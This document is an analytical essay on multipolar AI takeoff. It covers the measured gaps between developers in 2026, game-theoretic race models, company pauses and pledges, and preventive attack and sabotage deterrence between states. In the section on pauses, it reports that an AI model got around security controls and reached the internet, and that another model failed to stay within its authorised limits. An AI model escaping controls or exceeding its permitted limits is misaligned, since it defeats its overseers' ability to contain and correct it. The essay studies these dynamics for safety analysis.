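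This makes the comparison look worse than it probably is. All three intervals extend about eight points above the score and only three or four below it, which suggests that the models share much of the error. For example, if the top of the scale is too low, correcting it would raise rivals' scores together and leave the gap between them much the same. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method of November 2026, which allows direct comparisons between models and gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

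The new method also has a weakness, which Tim H (2026) pointed out two weeks later in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On an S-shaped curve, only an infinitely capable model would score 100%, so statisticians have to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. Counting it as 99.9% instead of 99% makes the implied distance between the model's capability and the test's difficulty about one and a half times as large. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, so this choice affects the comparisons that matter for polarity.

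The data show that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another in late 2026, but can't reliably show which was ahead in a given week.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points.

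At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months, not four. The conversion is rough because the best score rises in jumps, and a follower's lag depends on which jump it has just matched. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had become one of the first closed models above that level. A comparison on the Artificial Analysis index gives a similar result. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier when it was scored in June 2026. The best closed model was already nine points above GLM-5.2, so a follower with a short lag can still be much less capable than the leader.

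The most careful test of a single skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

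AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older, which wasn't among the leaders at cyberattacks even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. The lag has shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

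In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch index. That put it six to seven months behind the best closed models, which had reached 171. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American government test of writing attacks on known browser flaws, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

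Epoch AI has the longest data series on the gap between the United States and China. Every model that set a record on the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data end in December 2025, but the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable substitute for 2026 because the strongest of them were Chinese. On that basis, the best current estimate of the gap is four months for general ability and seven months for cybersecurity.

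Chinese companies may also look closer than they are. Developers can train specifically for well-known public tests, and a follower that does this more than the leader will appear to lag less. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it could be slightly overestimating the lag.

### Who is automating AI research

Test scores matter for a takeoff mainly because they indicate which developers could automate AI research, and when. The developers publish some figures on this, but each measures something different.

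Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the research Claude "led", which gave a figure of 26% for August 2026. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code by November, according to a headline in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026). The two figures differ so much because people may still choose the experiments, set the tasks and interpret the results even when an AI writes nearly all the code.

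OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. The goal is defined by task difficulty, so a company could reach it whether AI led 5% of its research or 50%. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. That figure is too old to compare with the others, and even a current one wouldn't show how much research Google had automated.

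The companies also have reasons to skew these numbers. A high figure impresses investors and recruits, while a low one may keep regulators away. Small differences in timing could also produce large differences in the figures. If Anthropic's share grew at a constant rate from its 1% in March, it nearly doubled every month, so a rival on the same path but two months behind would have been at about 7% in August.

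An outside test that gives every model the same tasks is better evidence for a comparison. Mantell and Stewart describe one in which Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own research organisation's work, including data analysis, short reports and study design. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help. Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied for first, but no model reliably met the organisation's standards. The models were weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, and open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

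At least two companies were automating parts of AI research at the same time in 2026, with models of similar ability. There is less evidence about Google. Nothing published shows how many weeks or months separate the companies in research automation, which is the lead that would matter at the start of a takeoff.

### What keeps developers close

Published research helps followers catch up by letting them skip the failed experiments behind a result. Even from a product announcement, rivals can learn that an approach works. Catching up can be fast. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the full version in December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following month. According to The Decoder, o1 led the Epoch index for just over three months, the longest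 any model had led since GPT-4.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which training runs failed and how to fix them. Theft can transfer a finished model in a day, though the thief still has to learn how to improve it. Both routes depend on people or computers that a developer can guard more closely once it has more to lose.

Followers can also train on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower gets good training material without working out how the leader's model learned to produce it, but it can copy only the answers that the leader's model gives. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. This explanation would make sense if the public versions of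 American models refused most requests for such attacks, since rivals would then have few good answers to copy.

Estimates of training compute show how much compute these channels can save. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. The American company xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, over 80 times as many as Moonshot used, and Grok 4 scored 147. A large supply of chips doesn't guarantee a lead, and matching a level another developer has reached takes much less compute than getting there first.

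Similar access to chips has helped the leading American companies. Five large cloud and internet companies owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in April 2026, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications. Several of them rent chips to AI developers or invest in them, so more than one developer can afford the largest training runs.

### What could drive them apart

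All the measurements so far are of models that outsiders could test. A developer may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing anything similar, and a delayed release or a pause in training can make it look further behind than it is. The public gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is about right if both keep models for three months before release, but if only one does, the gap is off by three months, which is more than the entire lead measured in September.

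OpenAI has begun to publish the perplexity of its base models over time, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a developer can calculate it long before a model becomes a product. This series shows only OpenAI's own progress, but if several developers measured perplexity on the same hidden text, outsiders could compare their unreleased models.

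Secrecy would also close off the channels that followers rely on. OpenAI has already restricted GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, to approved customers, according to PYMNTS. The restriction is meant to prevent misuse, but it also blocks rivals that want to copy the model's outputs. During a takeoff, a developer might not release its models at all.

Unequal computing power acts more slowly but has a stronger effect. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If each country used all its chips for AI research, and the speed of progress were proportional to the number of chips, a takeoff that took six months in the United States would take more than three and a half years in China. In practice, each developer uses only part of its country's chips. Moonshot's results also show that followers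 can do a lot with few chips, though imitation saves computing power only while followers have something left to imitate.

Shares of computing capacity can change quickly because the amount added doubles every nine months. At that rate, the chips installed in the latest nine months roughly equal all those installed before. If a developer bought none for nine months, its share of the total would halve. Export controls, a shortage of money or a lost supplier could therefore open a gap between developers within a year. They could hardly do so during a takeoff of a few months, because each developer would mostly have to use the chips it already had.

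### From today's leads to a fast takeoff

If each lead stayed the same in time, two takeoffs of six months would overlap as follows:

| Lead | Estimated length | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Anthropic, September 2026 | 7 weeks | 19 weeks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic over Google, October 2026 | 11 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Anthropic over October's best models, November 2026 | 4 months | 2 months |
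| Closed over open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months | 2 months |
| American over Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | none |

On these numbers, the developers in a six-month takeoff would mostly be American companies, with Chinese developers arriving near the end or afterwards. In a two-week takeoff, even a seven-week gap between developers would be too long for any overlap.

Some evidence suggests that leads stay short when progress speeds up. Epoch AI notes that Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry examined four measures of AI capability in April 2026 and found strong signs of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models. The leading companies kept overtaking one another throughout this period. But progress was slow to begin with and became only somewhat faster, and rivals still had months to study each release. A three-month lead, like the one o1 held,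 would last for half of a six-month takeoff.

The frequent changes of leader since 2024 also happened under conditions that a takeoff would probably remove. Companies sold access to their best models, researchers moved between companies, and people did most of the research, so a rival could catch up by hiring. Once a developer's own AI does the research, rivals have no researchers to hire away, as Bostrom pointed out. Similar chips and a shared limit on software progress would still help developers that are behind.

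If a takeoff began soon, the measured gaps make it fairly likely that two or three American companies would begin one within a few months of each other. The gaps are much weaker evidence of how close those companies would be three months later, because even a constant time lead can become a large capability gap.

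## Racing between developers that are close together

A developer with a lead of a few weeks can lose it by stopping to test its systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure, in which the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is. Later models change that result in several ways, and by the end of 2026 they could be compared with some real behavior by developers.

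### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI and the race ends. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

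Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking the leader is worthwhile when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the follower has no reason to overtake it. If Δ/*e* is above 1, the leader takes full precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*:

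| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

If the teams in the model are exactly level, disaster is certain at any enmity above zero. This extreme result depends on the assumption that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. In practice, some precautions slow development very little, and some, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improve the product.

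Capability and safety are measured on the same scale here, so Δ is the fraction of full precautions that the leader could take and still tie with a follower that took none. As a rough illustration in terms of time, if full precautions would take four months, a seven-week lead like the one measured in September 2026 gives a Δ of about 0.4, and with *e* = 1 the chance of disaster is about 60%. If they would take two years, the same lead gives a Δ of only 0.07 and the chance is 93%. The danger of a close race therefore depends as much on how long safety work takes as on the size of the lead.

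Adding teams usually increases the danger. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. With five teams instead of two, the top two are closer in capability on average, so the winner can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. More information also tends to increase the danger. The percentages below follow from the paper's formulas for *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

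| What the teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has only a small chance of gaining the lead by cutting safety a little, while a team that learns it has a close rival knows that it must cut. However, at low enmity and low μ, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with enmity *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

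### When several developers finish

Armstrong and his co-authors count only the winner's safety, because the race ends when one team succeeds. In a fast multipolar takeoff, several developers finish, and each of their systems might cause a disaster. If three systems each have a 90% chance of being safe, and the chances are independent, the probability that all three are safe is 0.9³, or about 73%. The chance that at least one is unsafe is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single system.

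If all three used the same method and either all succeeded or all failed, the joint risk would be only 10%. Unequal caution raises the joint risk. Two developers with a safety level of 0.99 and one with 0.5 have a joint risk of 51%, nearly all of it from the third. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this problem as a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everybody.

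Careless rivals also reduce the benefit of being careful. If a developer raises its own safety from 0.9 to 1 while two rivals are at 0.9, the chance that all goes well rises by about 8 percentage points. If the rivals are at 0.5, it rises by only 2.5 points.

On the other hand, a company may have less reason to cut safety if it expects to keep its customers and independence after finishing second. Suppose a race for a single prize would push the winner's safety level down to 0.6, a 40% risk. Three survivors would together be safer than that one winner if each had a safety level above about 0.84, since 0.84³ is roughly 0.6. Having several finishers can therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on how much the weaker competition raises each developer's safety standards.

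*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and his co-authors to a windfall clause, a promise developers make in advance to share extreme profits. The promise could lower enmity, *e* in the model, by making a rival's success more bearable. But when the leader's advantage is 0.1, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 only raises its safety from 0.1 to 0.2. Shared profits would also do little to reassure a developer that expected the winner to attack or disable it.

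### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (2019) adds the length of the race, which is the number of rounds, *W*, that a developer must complete to win. In every round, a developer that takes precautions pays for them and advances at speed 1, while one that ignores them pays nothing and advances faster but risks a disaster that harms only itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which uses the same game, two careful developers finish together and split the prize. During the race, developers divide the revenue from the AI market in proportion to their speed.

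The longer a race lasts, the less the prize matters relative to market revenue. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the market brings in 10 a round. In a race of five rounds, the prize averages 200 a round, or 20 times the revenue. In a race of 500 rounds, it averages 2 a round, or a fifth of the revenue.

A developer racing a careful rival can share the prize or try to win all of it by ignoring safety. If only the prize matters, ignoring safety has the higher expected value when the risk of disaster is below 50%. It is much less attractive if only revenue matters. A developer one and a half times as fast as its rival gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Assuming precautions cost nothing to keep or skip, ignoring safety then raises expected revenue only if the risk of losing everything is below about 17%.

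A fast takeoff resembles the short race if each round requires a new training run, since only a few runs would fit into six months. The developers would then choose mainly based on the prize. These calculations assume that a careless developer harms only itself. If its disaster would also destroy a careful rival, the rival gets no reward for its caution when the disaster happens.

### Dangerous followers

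In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, the follower affects the outcome only by putting pressure on the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper about races between states, lets the follower gamble too. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

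In this model, a smaller gap between developers can raise or lower the risk. If enmity is high and the follower's inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the follower deploys it before it is safe. Catching up then makes the follower more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or the follower has little chance of winning, it waits while it is behind. It starts taking risks once it catches up, so closing the gap increases the danger.

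The pattern also holds with more than two states. With three, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one follower, rather than a three-way tie or a single leader, when enmity and the follower's capability are at intermediate levels. Two American companies and a Chinese one were in roughly this position in late 2026, but nobody has measured the enmity or the chances of success that the result depends on.

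Partial progress on safety can backfire too. In one of the numerical examples by Stafford and his co-authors, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17%, and both hold back if it is above about 20%. A discovery that lowered that chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because states would start using a technology they had avoided.

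*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a race game chose unsafe development more often. In the two-player game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances by 1 each round if it plays safe and by 1.5 if it doesn't. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices raise a company's own risk of losing all its winnings, up to a maximum *p* for a company that never plays safe.

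| Strategies | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 each |
| Both always unsafe | 68 × (1 − *p*) each |
| One always unsafe, one always safe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) for the unsafe company, 5.4 for the safe one |

If the companies have to keep to one strategy throughout, then when *p* is below about 51%, the only stable outcome is that both cut corners, and when *p* is above about 92%, the only one is that both play safe. Between those values, both outcomes are stable, and each company will do what it expects its rival to do.

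The participants' behaviour supports the idea of the reckless follower, but people playing for game payoffs face much smaller stakes than a company or a government. *Humans Are More Diverse* also tested leading language models on the game and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did. Developers that take strategic advice from such models might therefore behave differently from the human players.

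### Whether rivals can slow down together

The existence of two stable outcomes is central to a dispute over whether AI racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not. It holds that racing is against a state's own interest because of the danger it brings and the likelihood that an opponent will race in response. If that is right, a rival's credible promise to slow down is valuable, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would only make racing more advantageous.

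Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found conditions under which each view holds. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. More capability raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's.

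If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint is. At intermediate risks, either can happen. Under restraint, a leader advances to some distance beyond the safety level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing until it draws level.

Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both advance at full speed, safety knowledge advances at half that speed, and the yearly risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the firms start level at the safety boundary, both prefer moving at the pace of safety research to racing forever when the risk is above about 10% a year, because they give up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth by slowing down. They might still race, since each might do better by racing while the other holds back.

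Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide new capabilities for three months, it can build a three-month lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information usually increases danger, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can change speed also use information to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace. Publishing results from unreleased models could therefore make a race safer when developers are trying to slow down, but more dangerous when none are prepared to.

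*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower developers would go under a common rule. The takeoff it models runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, with safety research fixed at 5%. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stand to gain.

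When the three developers race, each puts half its computing power into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to about 4%. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. Under Gan's formula, reaching 69 months means cutting the share from 50% to less than 0.1%, which is close to a complete pause.

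The companies in this model race because each wants to win more of the commercial prize and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed could cause. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. That share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These figures illustrate how such a race could work and aren't measurements of real companies' behavior. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The model can't reproduce this choice for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. If he instead keeps the strength fixed, a shorter takeoff makes the race even faster.

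Gan also found that openness could remove both causes. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everybody's systems and add to everybody's danger. The companies would then slow to the coordinated pace on their own. Partial openness doesn't have this effect, because a company that publishes three months late can still race for a three-month lead.

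### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company will hold back its models. In February, Anthropic weakened the policy by dropping a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of its models got around security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI said this second pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its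 authorised limits in internal tests. By late November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

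None of these statements set a speed, and neither did the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The voluntary accord calls for safety controls and audits but has no penalties. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up, although the audits could make development safer. Even a binding rule that raised safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%.

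At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long first stage of building a model. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models' capabilities. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

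The partial pause delayed pre-training by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow.

### Which conduct fits the models

Anthropic's February policy closely matches the basic race model, since a company that will pause only with a significant lead is more willing to put safety ahead of speed when Δ is large. Its handling of Mythos also fits the race model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

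The six-week delay in November also came when Anthropic was ahead, perhaps by about four months, which would make the delay roughly a third of its lead. However, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October. At that time, its best model was level with OpenAI's on public scores. Anthropic may have known it had something better in preparation, but the public record doesn't show that a lead prompted the decision.

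OpenAI's September pause is harder to reconcile with the basic model. OpenAI and Anthropic were at most a few weeks apart, which should have left almost no room for precautions. The pause makes more sense if a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when developers think the danger is higher, so the pause also fits that model if escaping AI agents led OpenAI to raise its estimate of the danger.

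Google kept releasing models, including four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may be refusing to slow down, or it may be acting like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's strategy of restraint, who races until it catches up. Its behaviour after catching up would be more informative. Google must also have trained at least some of these models before its rivals announced their pauses.

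The quick endorsements in September are weak evidence of cooperation, because agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to very little. The endorsements could still have had an effect if the companies were in the intermediate range, where each company's actions depend on what it expects the others to do. But the companies that later paused decided to do so separately and at different times, and none made its pause part of a joint timetable.

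### Other explanations

Competition law may explain why the companies acted separately. UA.News notes that an agreement between rivals to slow down could count as collusion, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. This risk would give companies that wanted to coordinate a reason to call for legislation instead of making a deal. In race models, they have another reason, because a law can bind a rival that would ignore a voluntary pledge.

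A company could make the same calls out of self-interest. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that large companies can afford and smaller competitors can't. Slower development could also please investors, because each new generation of models costs more to train. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. A company could have all these motives and still have a real concern about safety.

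Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The investor filing makes it likely that something was delayed, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the company still decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a different doubt. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". By competing at the front to make its example count, thezvi argues, it also encourages others to build superintelligence sooner. A company can set an example from second place as well, so Anthropic's strategy doesn't by itself require it to lead.

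### Waiting periods in a fast takeoff

Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running out of control. In the growth models, such a rule would set a minimum length for each round of improvement.

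The effect would be small at first and much larger in a takeoff. If a round takes three months, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer. If a round takes two weeks, the same wait doubles it, and a 60-day wait makes it more than five times as long. Developers could still make progress with older models during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

A company that waited alone could quickly lose its lead. Suppose two developers each need two weeks for a round of the same size, and one is six weeks, or three rounds, ahead. If only the leader waits two weeks after each round, its rival completes two rounds for each of the leader's and draws level after 12 weeks. A law requiring the wait would prevent this among American companies but would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according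 to Freedom Bunker.

For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a purely American slowdown is not enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China were determined to race, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Gan's common rule would add 51 months to the takeoff, more than four times the longest lead over China in Amodei's estimate.

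## Preventive attack and conflict between AI systems

A government that couldn't persuade a rival to slow down might consider stopping it by force. War would harm both, so some agreement should usually leave each of them better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. His answers apply directly to states that fear each other's AI projects, and partly to AI systems that bargain for themselves.

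### Why rational rivals fight

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1 in total. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4.

Such a deal can fail because each side has private information about its own forces, so the two may disagree about who would win. If both believe they have a 70% chance, both demand at least 0.6, and the demands add up to more than 1. Sharing information may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Some capabilities also stop working once the other side knows about them. A state that proved it could break into its rival's networks would show the rival which flaws to repair.

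A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. A rival that is about to become much stronger may offer a state a fair division today, but the state has no assurance that the rival won't demand more next year. The state may then prefer a preventive attack, made now because it expects to be weaker later.

Fearon's remaining explanation, to which he gave less weight, is that some stakes are hard to divide. World dominance looks like one of them, since two states can't each dominate the other. But they could run a joint AI project, or agree that neither will seek dominance. The hard part would be making sure both kept to the agreement, which is again a commitment problem.

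### A worked example of preventive attack

In this illustrative two-period example, the rising side's chance of winning a war is *p* now and *p* + *D* later. The two sides are dividing something worth 1 now and *w* later, so *w* measures how much the future matters compared with the present. Each side loses *c* from a war in either period, and the winner takes everything from then on.

If the declining side attacks now, it can expect

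(1 − *p*)(1 + *w*) − *c*

If it waits, the best it can hope for is to receive everything today, plus the most that the rising side would later concede to avoid a war:

1 + *w*(1 − *p* − *D*) + *c*

Attacking is better than even this very generous peace when

*wD* > *p* + 2*c*

Let *p* be 0.5 and *c* be 0.1. If the future counts as much as the present (*w* = 1), *D* has to exceed 0.7, which is impossible because a chance of winning that starts at 50% can't rise by more than 50 points. If the future counts ten times as much as the present (*w* = 10), *D* only has to exceed 0.07. The declining side would then attack to prevent an increase in its rival's chance of winning from 50% to 58%.

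A high *w* is plausible for AI, because whoever holds power at the end of a takeoff might keep it for a very long time. But war damage could last too. If it reduces everything the two sides later divide, the condition becomes *wD* > *p* + *c* + 2*wc*, and with *w* = 10 the threshold for *D* rises from 0.07 to 0.26. If each side would lose more than about 21% of everything at stake to lasting damage, as it surely would in a full nuclear exchange, no possible shift in power would justify an attack.

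The faster the shift, the more changes between one negotiation and the next. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning will increase by 0.3 in total. If the increase is spread evenly over 30 years, it is 0.01 a year, well below the threshold, so each year the rising side can offer enough to keep the peace. In a six-month takeoff, the whole increase might happen before the two governments finish one round of talks.

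However, *D* depends on relative strength. If two states go through equally fast takeoffs at the same time, neither state's chance of winning changes much, so neither has a motive for preventive attack. A fast takeoff is dangerous when growth is uneven, or when one side thinks it is. A state that sees a 25% chance of its rival gaining 0.4 expects an average shift of 0.1, which is above the threshold of 0.07. Both states could believe this about each other, and each could then attack to prevent a decline that would not have happened.

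A temporary lead can give first the follower and then the leader a motive to attack. In the growth example with a two-month lead, the leader became 3.36 times as capable as the follower, and two months later they were level again. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war rose from 50% to 80% and then fell back. The follower might attack early, before the gap widened. At the peak, the leader would be the side about to decline, and with *w* = 10 a shift of 0.04 would be enough to make it attack. A shared limit on software progress helps followers catch up, but it also limits how long the leader can attack with an advantage.

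All this assumes that nobody can enforce an agreement between the two sides. Courts can enforce contracts between American AI companies, which were the closest competitors in the 2026 measurements, and a company that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime. The United States and China have no such authority above them, and the measured gap between their developers was also longer than the gap between the American companies. The danger of preventive attack is therefore greatest between states, unless a company becomes too powerful for its own government to control.

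### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might avoid war by threatening something less drastic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would use espionage to monitor one another's AI projects. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would disrupt its project, starting with covert operations to spoil training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Every state would know this and so be deterred from making such a bid.

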